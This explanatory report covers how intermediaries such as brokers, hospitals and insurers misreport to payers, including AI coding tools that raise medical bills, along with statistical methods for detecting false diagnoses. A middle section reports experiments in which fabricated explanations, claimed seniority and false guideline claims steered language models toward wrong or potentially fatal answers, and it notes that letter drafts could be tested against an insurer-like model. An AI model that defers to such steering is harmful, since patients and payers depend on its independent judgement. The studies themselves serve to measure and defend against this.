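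A mortgage broker, who arranges a loan between a borrower and a lender, typically gets paid only if the loan goes through. Car dealers who arrange finance have a similar motive to get loans approved, since they can lose the sale if the lender refuses. Fannie Mae lists brokers and loan originators as possible participants in mortgage fraud, along with borrowers, appraisers and others. The first two types of fraud it lists are undisclosed liabilities and misrepresented income or employment. Fannie Mae wants lenders to look for these types of fraud, but its list doesn't measure how often brokers commit them.

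Lenders can also get data directly from the source, so that nobody has to type them in. Freddie Mac's promotional guide *Elevate the Borrower Homebuying Experience* (2025) recommends this for income, assets and employment, mainly because it is faster. It should also make manipulation harder, because an officer can't easily change a salary that comes straight from the employer's payroll. It offers less protection against leaving out a debt that appears in no linked record, such as a loan from a relative.

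### Intermediaries who work for the borrower

Borrowers can also pay credit-repair firms to dispute unfavourable entries in their credit reports. Many reports contain mistakes, and correcting them makes lending decisions more accurate. Lenders may also seek corrections for an applicant. Fannie Mae's *Erroneous Credit Report Data* (2015) tells underwriters who have documented evidence of a significant error to work with the credit bureau to correct it.

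A credit repair firm that is paid to remove negative entries has a reason to dispute accurate ones too. Under American law, a credit bureau must generally investigate a dispute within about 30 days and delete anything it cannot verify. An accurate record of a missed payment can therefore disappear if the original lender has lost the paperwork or doesn't reply. The Credit Repair Organizations Act forbids these firms from making misleading statements about a client's creditworthiness to bureaus or lenders, but a letter disputing an accurate entry may look much like one disputing an error.

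Other firms sell access to a stranger's good credit record. A credit card holder can add another person as an authorised user, and the account's history then often appears in that person's credit report. Parents do this for their children, and spouses for each other. The firms pay cardholders with long, clean histories to add customers they have never met. The customer's score may rise although their finances and habits have not changed. The entry can be accurate, since the customer really is an authorised user, so checking it against the card company's records would reveal nothing wrong.

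A scoring model could end the trade by ignoring all authorised-user accounts. But the model would then lose useful information about people who share a card with a spouse and help pay the bill, some of whom have little other credit history.

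## Language models that write and read the inputs

The loan officers at the European bank had to type in every new figure themselves, and insurers that want more diagnosis codes have long paid people to read charts. Language models, AI systems that process and produce text, can now do much of this work. Hospitals use them to write notes and choose billing codes. Insurers are the intermediaries in Medicare Advantage, but when a hospital bills them they are the decision makers, and they increasingly use AI to check what hospitals send.

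### From a conversation to a bill

*Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) describes how two kinds of tool work together. An ambient scribe listens to a clinician's conversation with a patient and drafts a note. Coding software then reads the note, along with laboratory results and the patient's list of known problems, and proposes diagnoses that the hospital can bill for.

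American insurers mostly pay for hospital stays by diagnosis-related group (DRG), a category of similar admissions with a set price. Many types of admission have more than one price tier, and a secondary diagnosis (a condition other than the main reason for the stay) can move a patient into a higher tier.

Suppose an insurer pays $20,000 for a bowel operation without complications and $27,000 for one with a complication. After the operation, a blood test shows that the patient's haemoglobin has fallen. The surgeon expected this, did nothing about it and left it out of the note, so a human coder would probably have billed $20,000. The software finds the test result and suggests a diagnosis of anaemia from blood loss. If the surgeon accepts it, the hospital receives another $7,000 for the same care. The test result is genuine, so nobody has lied if the surgeon sincerely agrees with the diagnosis.

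Scribes can also affect payment for outpatient visits. Doctors bill these at one of several levels, depending on how complex the visit was, and a fuller note can justify a higher level.

In the simple model of an insurer's choice, the best overstatement was θ/H, where H included the wages of people who search charts. If software halves H, the overstatement and the extra payment both double. Software may also weaken the restraint of professional norms. A doctor who would never invent a diagnosis may well accept one that appears on the screen next to a laboratory value, and the hospital can cite that value if an auditor asks for evidence.

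The software could also look for diagnoses that the record doesn't support, but a hospital earns nothing by removing them. Vendors advertise the income their tools bring in. Wennberg and colleagues cite one company that claims its scribe earns hospitals an extra $13,000 per clinician per year, and another that promises a five-to-one return on its coding software. These are marketing claims, so the true gains may be smaller.

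Hospitals were coding more heavily well before these tools became common. Wennberg and colleagues mention that federal inspectors found a steady shift towards higher-severity bills in Medicare between 2014 and 2019. Any estimate of AI's effect on coding has to account for that earlier trend.

### The Blue Cross Blue Shield estimates

The best-known estimate comes from the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA), a federation of 31 American health insurance companies. In September 2026 it reported that more complex hospital billing had cost its member companies $942 million over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023. Secondary diagnoses accounted for $653 million of that (Niasse, 2026, *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*). The companies cover more than 100 million people, so the extra cost was less than $5 per person per year.

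Wilkins (2026) reports in *AI Battle Between Insurers and Hospitals Jacked Up Patient Prices* that the share of hospital stays billed as medically complex rose from 37 per cent at the start of 2023 to 40 per cent at the end of 2025. Some diagnoses grew much faster. Among patients who had major bowel surgery, recorded partial blockages of the intestine rose by 55 per cent and recorded excess acid in the body by 33 per cent. Anaemia diagnoses also increased, but blood transfusions did not. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA) argues that sicker patients would have needed more treatment, so AI must be finding more conditions to bill for.

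A comparison with 2023 can show that billing changed, but not why. More than 60 per cent of hospital systems began using AI coding tools as complex coding grew, which is consistent with BCBSA's explanation. Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026) notes that the association's release names no hospitals or software companies and doesn't establish that any particular diagnosis was improper. Luke Chalker, a co-author of the analysis, told CNBC that AI tools appear to be one of several factors contributing to coding intensity. His colleague Razia Hashmi asked why two similar hospitals with similar patients would diverge. According to Muoio's *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (2026), she accepted that some of the difference might be correct coding but thought upcoding with the help of technology was more likely.

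BCBSA also has an interest in the answer, because its members pay these bills and can use evidence of upcoding when they negotiate prices or dispute claims.

The brief by Wennberg and colleagues, which BCBSA published in March 2026, compares hospitals in more detail, using claims from April 2022 to March 2025. To estimate the cost of heavier coding, the analysts calculated what later admissions would have cost if the mix of complex and simple cases had stayed as it was in 2022–2023. This removes the effect of rising prices, but it counts any real decline in patients' health as heavier coding.

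Their clearest example is anaemia after childbirth. They divided hospitals into those where the share of maternity stays with this diagnosis had grown by more than 30 per cent and those where it had not.

| Hospitals | Stays with anaemia code, spring 2022 | Stays with anaemia code, early 2025 | Stays with transfusion, spring 2022 | Stays with transfusion, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth in anaemia codes | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
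| Others | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The fast-growing hospitals started far below the others, so almost half of their increase only brought them up to the level where the others began. They may have been missing cases in 2022. But they then went well past the other hospitals, which is harder to explain as catching up. The analysts picked these hospitals because their codes had grown, not because they used AI, so the comparison is weak evidence about what caused the growth.

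Transfusions are also a rough check on the diagnosis of anaemia. HealthLeaders, a trade publication, reports the objection that a transfusion is one possible treatment for anaemia, not the threshold for diagnosing it. A woman with a mild case may need only iron tablets, though the higher price tier exists to cover more expensive care.

One Blue Cross company checked patients' charts, which are stronger evidence than claims alone. It chose a hospital system where the share of maternity stays with the anaemia code had risen from 2.9 per cent in 2022 to 23.5 per cent in 2024. Working with an obstetrician, it found that fewer than 20 per cent of the audited cases met established clinical criteria. The company had chosen an extreme case and stood to gain from the result. The brief also doesn't give the number of charts or the criteria. Still, better record-keeping can hardly explain a failure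 rate of over 80 per cent. The audit doesn't show whether AI suggested the diagnoses.

Complex coding as a whole also grew unevenly. In the tenth of hospitals where it grew most, the share of complex stays rose from 46.8 to 59.8 per cent, compared with a rise from 51.2 to 55.4 per cent elsewhere. These shares are higher than those in the September analysis, perhaps because the March brief counts only types of admission that have several tiers. Cutting every hospital's prices would therefore have the same drawback as Medicare's uniform deduction, at least until nearly all hospitals use similar software.

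HFMA (2026), an association of health finance managers, reports that the March research attributed $663 million of extra inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion of extra outpatient spending to AI-enabled coding over three years. The inpatient figure overlaps with the September estimate, so adding the two would double-count some spending.

### The hospitals' and vendors' replies

Hospitals say that their patients are older and have more complex conditions, and that AI helps record those conditions properly. The American Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) adds that insurers have been upcoding too. The Medicare Advantage evidence gives some support to this accusation, but it is irrelevant to whether hospitals also upcode. An ageing population could explain a slow rise everywhere, but it doesn't explain well why one diagnosis tripled at some hospitals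 and barely rose at others.

Companies that sell the tools say that the software corrects years of under-documentation and that the billing system is at fault (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, told CNBC that many of the new diagnoses are legitimate ones that hospitals had previously missed, but that some raise the payment without affecting the patient's care.

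Both sides could be right about the same bill because, as in Medicare Advantage, accurate codes can still lead to overpayment if prices were set when coding was less intensive. Insurers could correct this by recalculating the prices, without accusing anyone of fraud.

Trilliant Health, a market research company outside the dispute, used claims from all types of insurer to study outpatient billing at six large hospitals. It found that coding intensity increased after they adopted AI scribes, according to ACDIS's *AI scribes indicate a shift in coding intensity and reimbursement*. This is closer to a test of the tools than BCBSA's comparison because it starts from hospitals known to use them. But six hospitals is a small sample, and HFMA reports that Trilliant cautions that doctors may have under-coded visits before. A doctor who handles four problems in 15 minutes may have time to write up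 only two, whereas a scribe can record all four.

### When a model reads the text

A payment formula that uses only codes is not affected by how well a doctor writes, but a language model that reads a letter or clinical note may respond to its tone, the writer's seniority and which facts the writer chose to mention. An intermediary can therefore influence the model without entering a false value, for instance by describing a patient's pain at length and leaving out a normal scan.

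In the August 2026 persuasion experiments, Zhu and colleagues gave three models 308 multiple-choice questions about clinical cases. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024), Alibaba's Qwen3.7-plus (2026) and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 (2026). With no outside opinion, they answered 71, 75 and 81 per cent correctly, respectively. The researchers then added a doctor's opinion to the same cases and varied who the doctor was and how they argued.

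Seniority made a difference even when the doctor gave no reasons. GPT-4o switched to a medical student's answer in 2.0 per cent of the cases where they disagreed, and to a specialist's in 12.8 per cent. For Claude Sonnet 5 the figures were 3.5 and 14.4 per cent, while Qwen3.7-plus never went above 6.3 per cent. A claimed track record had a similar effect, although the models could not check it. When the researchers told the models that the doctor had been right in all nine previous cases and the model wrong in all nine, GPT-4o abandoned 12.0 per cent of its correct answers, Claude Sonnet 5 abandoned 11.1 per cent and Qwen3.7-plus 4.8 per cent.

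Arguments worked far better than credentials. In a test of GPT-4o, correct answers came with genuine explanations and wrong answers came with fabricated ones.

| What the doctor offered | Correct answers GPT-4o abandoned | Wrong answers GPT-4o corrected |
|---|---|---|
| An answer only | 1.2% | 19.6% |
| An answer and a claim of authority | 3.8% | 28.3% |
| An answer and an explanation | 31.2% | 93.5% |
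| All three | 38.7% | 97.8% |

GPT-4o had written the false explanations itself, so an intermediary would not need medical skill to produce something similar.

A payer can't solve this by making its model ignore doctors, because the model would also miss their valid corrections. GPT-4o initially got 216 of the 308 cases right and 92 wrong. At the rates in the third row, it would correct about 86 errors if every doctor argued for the right answer, and abandon about 67 correct answers if every doctor argued for a wrong one. On these numbers, using doctors' arguments would do more good than harm unless more than about 56 per cent of doctors argued for wrong answers. The balance would probably be worse for an insurer, since doctors who want approval have most reason to argue hard when the evidence is weak.

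Groups were more persuasive than individuals. GPT-4o gave up 1.4 per cent of its correct answers when one physician proposed a particular wrong answer, 22.0 per cent when three did and 24.1 per cent when a hospital review committee did. Adding a claim that current guidelines supported GPT-4o's original answer cut all three figures to 1.3 per cent or less. GPT-4o never looked up the guidelines, so a false claim about them would presumably have worked just as well.

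In one of the tests, an insurer would not have caught bad decisions by sending the ones its model was unsure about to a human. In high-risk cases with strong evidence, after a doctor with a supposedly perfect record had given an opinion, GPT-4o reported an average confidence of 91.5 out of 100 when it was wrong and 92.0 when it was right.

These were exam questions with five options and one correct answer, and the largest effects come from the oldest of the three models. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, used a harder task and more models. They tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The versions differed partly in how much reasoning they did before answering. Each model first listed possible diagnoses and next steps by itself. It then received the same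 case with a clinician's reasoning and an instruction to do its own analysis.

The models copied a good deal despite the instruction. After reading an expert's reasoning, they listed at least three of the expert's diagnoses in 93.5 per cent of runs, up from 65.8 per cent. For next steps, the share rose from 20.3 to 53.8 per cent. Lopez and colleagues call this "content steering" and note that clinicians may find it hard to detect, because the borrowed ideas look like independent conclusions. If an insurer uses a model for a second opinion, the model may therefore partly repeat the first opinion.

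Expert reasoning made all 21 versions more likely to list the correct diagnosis, by 20.4 percentage points on average, though they could copy it from the expert's list. Misleading reasoning, in which the clinician had missed the correct diagnosis, made the versions less likely to list it, by 5.4 points on average. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting lost none. GPT-5's loss fell from 10.4 points without reasoning to between 1.7 and 4.4 at higher reasoning settings, but more reasoning made no consistent difference to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

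The misleading clinicians also recommended some harmful next steps. GPT-4o repeated 77.8 per cent of those that independent clinicians rated as potentially fatal, compared with 25.9 per cent for GPT-5 and 11.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro at their highest reasoning settings. When the researchers ran each model 20 times and kept only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs, the average rate for potentially fatal steps fell from 32.1 to 5.3 per cent. This method filters out steps that a model copies only occasionally, but it can't remove those it copies nearly every time. Prompts that drew attention to the clinician's uncertainty also helped the three models the researchers tried them on. An insurer could add such a prompt itself, without relying on doctors to admit doubt.

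No doctor in either set of experiments stood to gain from the model's answer. The results show how far a motivated intermediary might be able to push these models, but they don't measure how often anyone does so. Researchers have also tested whether commercial models will falsify medical documents.

### Treatment approval with AI on both sides

American insurers often require doctors to get approval, called prior authorisation, before giving certain treatments. PHTI's *Administrative AI Current Use and Potential Impact* (2026) describes how doctors' offices now use AI to automate their requests and insurers use it to sort and evaluate them.

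Writing a detailed letter used to take a doctor time, so doctors had some reason to save their best letters for the patients who most needed them. If software can write a good letter in seconds, weak requests may look as strong as any other, and the insurer will learn less from the letters. The insurer could respond by asking for more documents or refusing more requests. As with a higher cut-off, patients who qualify would then need a stronger case to be approved, and those whose doctors don't have the software would find this hardest.

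Software also makes repeated entry easier. A doctor's office could have software draft many versions of a letter, test them on a model similar to the insurer's, and send only the version that did best. Unlike the European bank, the insurer would have no record of the other versions.

Hospitals, in turn, complain that insurers use software to deny claims or to pay for a less serious condition than the one billed. Chalker told CNBC that a qualified clinician reviews every clinical denial at Blue Cross companies. That offers some protection, but a reviewer who starts from a model's confidently worded summary may miss its errors.

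Researchers have separately measured hospitals' bills and how easily models are persuaded, but most figures for what happens when hospitals and insurers both use AI are forecasts. The insurer UnitedHealth Group expects AI to save it nearly $1 billion in 2026, and the hospital company HCA Healthcare expects to save about $400 million, according to PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill*. Both forecasts could be right without health care becoming cheaper, because some of what one side saves may be money the other loses. PHTI warns that AI could increase administrative activity without lowering its cost. Whaley fears an "administrative arms race" in which both sides buy expensive tools that do nothing for patients.

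Mehmet Oz, the head of CMS, told a conference in September 2026 that AI would "turbocharge" existing billing systems and so raise healthcare costs in the short term, but that later savings would make this worthwhile (Hughes 2026, *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*). The billing data fit the predicted rise better than the predicted savings. Faster software alone won't lower hospital bills as long as each extra diagnosis can raise the price of a stay.

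## Measuring how much intermediaries misreport

Suppose one insurer reports diabetes in 10 per cent of its members and another in 14 per cent. The second insurer may have sicker members, its doctors may be better at finding diabetes, or it may report diabetes in people who don't have it. The payer sees only the reported rates, which fit all three explanations.

The official estimates of coding intensity don't separate these explanations either, because MedPAC counts as coding any difference in risk scores that demographics don't explain. *Insurer-Level Estimates of Revenue From Differential Coding in Medicare Advantage* (2025) puts the average Medicare Advantage risk score in 2021 at 1.26, against 1.07 for a comparable group in traditional Medicare, but this gap also includes both accurate and false diagnoses.

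### Why false reports rarely stand out

Payers often look for fraud by flagging records that are unlike the rest. This can catch a clinic that bills for 30 hours of treatment in one day, but a false diagnosis may not look unusual. If an insurer adds a diabetes code to the record of an overweight 75-year-old with high blood pressure, the record looks like those of many people who do have diabetes.

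When manipulation is common, it also changes what looks normal. If nine out of ten insurers add false codes for 5 per cent of their members, the honest insurer is the outlier. Small changes are hard to spot because rates ordinarily vary between insurers. A reported rate of 11 per cent, when the true rate is 10, is probably well within that variation.

*Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification* (Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested an outlier detector called a one-class support vector machine, which learns from honest data what genuine cases look like, then flags reported cases that don't fit. The researchers used the characteristics of 30,000 real credit card customers to simulate loan applications in which some people misstated their employment status. They varied the true share of false reports from zero to 20 per cent, but the detector's estimate didn't change,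 because the false cases were still plausible. On Medicare data, its estimates were much the same for every diagnosis and insurer.

### Ranking insurers

Chang and colleagues instead model the insurer's incentives. An insurer chooses the reported rate d of a diagnosis to maximize R(d) − λc(d − d*), where d* is the true rate, R is the payment and c is the cost of overstating the rate. The gaming deterrence parameter λ scales that cost, so an insurer with a low λ is more willing to misreport. Each insurer has its own λ, but R and c are the same for all.

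In the simplest version, R(d) is just d and c is the square of the overstatement. The insurer then does best by overstating the rate by 1/(2λ). An insurer with a λ of 10 adds 5 percentage points to the true rate, and one with a λ of 30 adds about 1.7.

A payer that knew the true rate could calculate λ from the report. Suppose an insurer reports a rate of 10 per cent. If none of its members has the disease, λ is 5. If the true rate is 5 per cent, λ is 10, and if the true rate is 9 per cent, λ is 50. As the true rate approaches 10 per cent, λ grows without limit. A payer that doesn't know the true rate can therefore conclude only that λ is at least 5. Chang and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, a report can give only a lower bound on λ.

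It would be a mistake to rank insurers by this lower bound, as their example shows.

| | Insurer 1 | Insurer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True λ | 10 | 30 |
| True rate of the disease | 5% | 12% |
| Reported rate | 10% | 13.7% |
| Lower bound on λ | 5 | 3.66 |

Insurer 2 is more honest, but its bound is lower because its members are sicker. A payer that relied on the bounds would investigate the wrong insurer.

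The payer can avoid this by comparing what each insurer would report for the same patients. Insurer 2 reports that 13.7 per cent of its members have the disease, when 12 per cent do. Insurer 1 would report 17 per cent for the same members. Chang and colleagues prove that, for any group of patients, the insurer that would report the higher rate has the lower λ. The payer can therefore rank insurers correctly without knowing the true rate.

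Nobody can observe what one insurer would have reported for another's members, so the researchers estimate it from similar patients. They train a model to predict a diagnosis from a patient's characteristics and insurer. For every pair of insurers, they then switch only the insurer in the data and measure how much the predicted rate changes. The ranking depends only on the direction of each difference, so moderate errors matter only when the difference between two insurers is small.

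The estimate is sound only if the data include every characteristic that affects both which insurer a patient chooses and whether the patient gets the diagnosis. Each insurer must also have some patients of every kind, so that similar patients can be compared across insurers. The model can correct for some insurers having sicker members, but it attributes all remaining differences to gaming. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores differences in the quality of care. An insurer whose doctors are unusually good at finding diabetes would rank as one of the worst offenders.

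A ranking also doesn't show how much anyone misreports. One insurer would rank first even if all of them were honest. Chang and colleagues describe a way to decide whether an insurer's overstatement exceeds a chosen limit. To use it, the payer would need to know how quickly rewards and costs rise and have a range for the true rate. They doubt that a payer could meet these conditions in Medicare.

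They tested the ranking on simulated data with 20 insurers, 500 patients per insurer and known values of λ. In the main test, the insurers most willing to game had the healthiest members. Auditing the seven top-ranked insurers caught 86 per cent of the five worst offenders on average, while an outlier detector caught 52 per cent and picking seven insurers at random would catch 35 per cent. When health differed most between insurers, auditing those with the highest reported rates was worse than picking at random, because many of them simply had sick members.

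The method's advantage over the outlier detector disappeared when all insurers had similar members. The researchers also built the simulated data to meet the method's assumptions, recording every relevant characteristic and making gaming the only difference between insurers. The test therefore shows that the ranking works when its assumptions hold, but not whether they hold for real insurers.

The test on real data does little to settle that. Private insurers' claims data are not widely available, so Chang and colleagues used records of 37,893 people in traditional Medicare and treated each state as a single intermediary. They ranked the states by how readily doctors recorded uncomplicated diabetes in 2019, given patients' demographics and 2018 diagnoses, and compared the ranking with 104 statistics on each state's health care.

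States with more for-profit providers tended to rank as more prone to gaming, as the researchers expected, but the correlations were weak. The strongest positive correlation was 0.29, with the share of outpatient physical therapy and speech providers that are for-profit. The next was 0.27, with the ratio of for-profit to non-profit hospitals. Only the first was statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and about five of the 104 statistics searched would be expected to reach that level by chance. A state also doesn't decide what to report, and most doctors in traditional Medicare gain little from a diabetes code. A follow-up paper, *Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage* (Chang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), applies rankings to Medicare Advantage contracts, which fit the theory much better. A payer could use such a ranking to choose whom to audit.

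### Using deaths to detect false diagnoses

Zapzalka and colleagues estimate what share of an insurer's reported cases are false by using the fact that a false diagnosis doesn't change a patient's health. Heart failure makes a person more likely to die, so if an insurer reports it in many people who don't have it, the diagnosis will be a weaker predictor of death in that insurer's records than in an honest insurer's. Berg and colleagues' loan study relied on the similar fact that entering a smaller debt doesn't make a borrower more likely to repay.

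Suppose honest records show that 25 per cent of people with a disease die within a year, compared with 5 per cent of similar people without it. The disease raises the risk by 20 percentage points. An insurer reports the disease in 100 members, but only 80 of them have it. About 20 of those 80 will die within the year, as will about one of the 20 who don't have the disease. The death rate among the reported patients is 21 per cent, which is only 16 points above the rate for people without the disease.

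Zapzalka and colleagues calculate the misreporting rate, the share of reported cases that are false, as

(τ′ − τ) / δ′

- τ is the difference in death rates between the insurer's members with and without the reported diagnosis, after allowing for other characteristics. In the example it is 16 points.
- τ′ is the difference that the disease really makes for people like those with the reported diagnosis, estimated from honest records. Here it is 20 points.
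- δ′ is the difference that the disease would make for people like those without the reported diagnosis. Here it is also 20 points, but it could be smaller if those people are younger, for instance.

The result is (20 − 16)/20, or 20 per cent, which is the true share.

Genuine modification doesn't distort this calculation. If the insurer prevents the disease in half of the people who would have had it, it will report fewer cases, but the people who do fall ill will still die at the usual rate. Someone who compared only how often insurers report a disease would mistake prevention for honesty. In the simulated loan data, where applicants could find jobs or lie about having them, Zapzalka and colleagues' estimates stayed accurate however many found jobs.

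### What the Medicare data show

To apply the formula, Zapzalka and colleagues studied 166,539 people who had been in traditional Medicare throughout 2018 and joined a private insurer in 2019. Their 2018 diagnoses came from doctors in traditional Medicare, who had little reason to inflate them, and their 2019 diagnoses came from the new insurer. The researchers estimated how strongly each 2019 diagnosis predicted death that year, allowing for age, sex, race and the 2018 diagnoses. They compared the results with those for 868,255 people who stayed in traditional Medicare.

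Some diagnoses do not affect Medicare's payments, so insurers gain nothing by inventing them. If the method works, it should find almost no misreporting of these diagnoses. This check is useful because nobody knows the true misreporting rate for the diagnoses that do affect payments.

The method works only for diseases that greatly raise the risk of death. If a disease raises that risk by 20 percentage points, an error of one point in τ changes the estimated misreporting rate by 5 points. If it raises the risk by only 2 points, the same error changes the estimate by 50 points. The researchers therefore kept only diagnoses that raised the risk by more than 10 points and appeared in at least 1 per cent of the people who switched. Eight of 83 paid diagnoses and two of 99 unpaid ones qualified.

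| Diagnosis | Affects payment | Estimated share false | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delirium and encephalopathy | No | −1.1% | −10.1 to 6.4% |
| Fluid or air around the lungs | No | −1.8% | −7.4 to 1.2% |
| Paralysis of one side of the body | Yes | 21.4% | 2.6 to 31.1% |
| Malnutrition | Yes | 16.5% | 5.4 to 24.1% |
| Metastatic cancer and acute leukaemia | Yes | 14.8% | 3.2 to 24.8% |
| Sepsis and shock | Yes | 14.7% | −0.6 to 19.2% |
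| Heart attack | Yes | 8.7% | −3.9 to 19.8% |
| Heart or lung failure and shock | Yes | 4.4% | 1.4 to 14.6% |
| Acute kidney failure | Yes | 2.7% | −3.1 to 13.3% |
| Artificial openings for feeding or elimination | Yes | −1.7% | −10.9 to 16.9% |

(A share can't really be negative, but an estimate can fall below zero by chance.)

The estimates for both unpaid diagnoses are close to zero, as they should be. Four of the eight paid diagnoses have intervals entirely above zero. One of those four is malnutrition, which Medicare later removed from the payment formula. But the intervals are wide, so the share of malnutrition diagnoses that are false could be anywhere from about one in 20 to one in four.

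The researchers also tried a simple comparison of how often insurers and traditional Medicare recorded a diagnosis in similar people. For the two paid and two unpaid diagnoses they examined most closely, the comparison gave negative misreporting rates, meaning insurers recorded them less often than expected. If the estimates based on deaths are right, an insurer can report a disease less often than expected and still report it falsely in some patients.

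Zapzalka and colleagues then split the results for metastatic cancer into five groups, one for each of the four largest private insurers and one for all the smaller ones combined. The misreporting rate was clearly above zero for two of the five. The other three may also have misreported, but only 2,646 of the people who switched had the diagnosis, which leaves few in each group. For delirium, which insurers are not paid for, none of the five had a rate clearly different from zero.

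*Coding intensity variation in Medicare Advantage* (2025) also uses deaths, but to measure coding intensity. It infers how ill a plan's members are from their death rate and compares this with their risk scores. Using 2014 data, it estimates average coding inflation at 8.4 per cent, with a range of 3.4 to 12.7 per cent among the eight largest insurers. This method covers far more than a few deadly diseases, but it cannot separate false diagnoses from true ones that doctors in traditional Medicare would not have recorded.

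### True diagnoses that look false

*Exposure to the new Medicare Advantage risk adjustment model varies across insurers* explains that Medicare's payment formula assumes members of private plans are as ill as people in traditional Medicare with the same recorded diagnoses. The comparison of death rates tests this assumption. But the assumption might fail for reasons other than false reports, and false reports can be harder to detect than in the simple example. The table below varies that example, with 100 reported patients in each row and traditional Medicare's figures held at 25 and 5 per cent.

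| What the 100 reports contain | Deaths | Estimated share false | True share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 ordinary cases, 20 healthy people | 21 | 20% | 20% |
| 80 ordinary cases, 20 mild cases with a 10% risk of death | 22 | 15% | 0% |
| 100 ordinary cases, with better care that cuts the risk to 21% | 21 | 20% | 0% |
| 80 ordinary cases, 20 frail people without the disease who have a 15% risk | 23 | 10% | 20% |

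Mild cases are probably the most serious problem for the method used by Zapzalka and colleagues. They say it can distinguish misreporting from real differences in care, including the discovery of illnesses that traditional Medicare would have missed. That is true only if the newly discovered cases are as deadly as the rest. Carlin, Feldman and Jung (2026) give reason to doubt that they are in *Risk Adjustment in the Medicare Advantage Population Using Encounter Data*. They fitted Medicare's payment formula separately to data from private plans and from traditional Medicare. Private plans recorded morbid obesity 88 per cent more often, and the diagnosis predicted a much smaller increase in the use of care in private plans than in traditional Medicare. For heart arrhythmias, which the two programmes recorded about equally often, the predicted increases were nearly identical.

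Carlin and colleagues attribute such differences partly to heavier recording, which brings in healthier patients. Those patients would presumably weaken the link with death too. Malnutrition ranges from slight to severe, so mild cases could explain some of the malnutrition result. They are less likely to explain the result for metastatic cancer, which is seldom mild.

The method found no apparent misreporting of delirium, an unpaid diagnosis, which suggests that private insurers don't detect all illnesses better. They might still detect paid illnesses better, because they have a reason to search charts only for diagnoses that raise their payments. Such searches would find extra mild cases of paid illnesses and no extra cases of unpaid ones, which would produce the pattern in Zapzalka and colleagues' results even if every code were accurate.

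The check is better at detecting problems that affect all diagnoses. For instance, the sample includes people who joined a private insurer partway through 2019. Someone who switched in July must have survived until July, which makes deaths rarer among people who switched and could make every diagnosis look less deadly than it is. That bias should have raised the estimates for unpaid diagnoses too, but they stayed near zero. But the check could easily miss a bias of a few percentage points, because it has only two unpaid diagnoses and such wide intervals.

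Differences in care may affect some diseases and not others. Carlin and colleagues found that members of private plans used about 21 per cent less care than people in traditional Medicare, although their recorded health risk was 5 per cent higher. Heavier coding could explain part of that gap, but Carlin and colleagues also suspect that private plans adopt cheaper drugs for rheumatoid arthritis sooner. Zapzalka and colleagues' method will count some survivors as false diagnoses if an insurer's cancer care saves lives, and it will miss false diagnoses if the insurer delays treatment and more patients die.

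Zapzalka and colleagues name hidden confounding as the main limitation, meaning that some characteristic missing from the data, such as smoking or poverty, affects both the diagnosis and the risk of death. A hidden factor that works the same way in both programmes should largely cancel out, because the method compares the two. Confounding is a bigger problem if the people who switch differ from those who stay, as MedPAC's findings on favourable selection suggest. If cancer patients who feel well are more willing to change insurers than those who are close to death, the diagnosis will look less deadly among people who switched, even without false reports. The delirium check might miss this kind of selection, because delirium usually comes on suddenly and few people would have it in mind when choosing an insurer.

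The last row of the table shows an error in the other direction. The formula assumes that insurers misreport a random selection of the people without the disease. In practice, insurers look for members who seem likely to have a condition, and those people may be frailer than average in ways that the data don't capture. If they are, their deaths make the false diagnoses look more genuine, and the method underestimates misreporting.

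### Is traditional Medicare a clean comparison?

Zapzalka and colleagues treat diagnosis records in traditional Medicare as accurate. But doctors there leave out many illnesses, especially chronic ones they recorded in an earlier year. *Medicare Advantage coding differences drove $33B in extra payments*, from Becker's, reports that private insurers' higher scores come partly from recording the same conditions again each year.

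The effect on the estimate depends on which patients the doctors leave out. In the original example, suppose that 5 per cent of the people without the diagnosis in traditional Medicare do have the disease, and that they are as ill as those with the diagnosis. Their deaths raise the death rate in the undiagnosed group from 5 to 6 per cent, so the disease appears to raise the risk by 19 points instead of 20. The estimated share of false reports then falls from 20 to about 16 per cent. If doctors mostly leave out mild cases, the recorded cases will be unusually deadly, so the disease will seem more dangerous than it is and the method may exaggerate misreporting.

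Some doctors in traditional Medicare also have a reason to record more diagnoses, because they belong to groups that can gain from higher risk scores. Carlin and colleagues report that recorded morbid obesity in traditional Medicare rose by 53 per cent during their study, about twice as fast as national health surveys suggest it should have. If traditional Medicare also contains false diagnoses, the method measures only how much more private insurers misreport than traditional Medicare does.

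Even if these assumptions all held, the results would describe only people who had recently switched. *Advancing the measurement of favorable selection in Medicare Advantage* describes a similar difficulty with MedPAC's estimates of selection, which start with people who switch and rely on findings from other studies to cover everyone else. An insurer might misreport more for long-standing members because it has had more time to search their charts, or less because it already has plenty of codes for them, and the data don't show which.

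### Tracking new diagnoses through the year

Most measures of coding count diagnoses at the end of a year. Enache and Rose propose tracking when new diagnoses appear, so that researchers can notice a change in coding soon after a payment formula changes. They measure the time until a diagnosis is first reported, using a method borrowed from clinical trials, which often measure the time until an event such as a relapse.

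Suppose an insurer has newly reported heart arrhythmia in 2, 4 and 6 per cent of its members by the end of the first, second and third quarters respectively. The sum, 0.12 quarters, is the average time per member that a new arrhythmia diagnosis has been on record by the end of the year. If the figures in traditional Medicare are 1, 2 and 3 per cent, the average there is 0.06 quarters. The difference is 0.06 quarters, or about five days per member. This difference grows if the insurer reports more new cases or reports them sooner.

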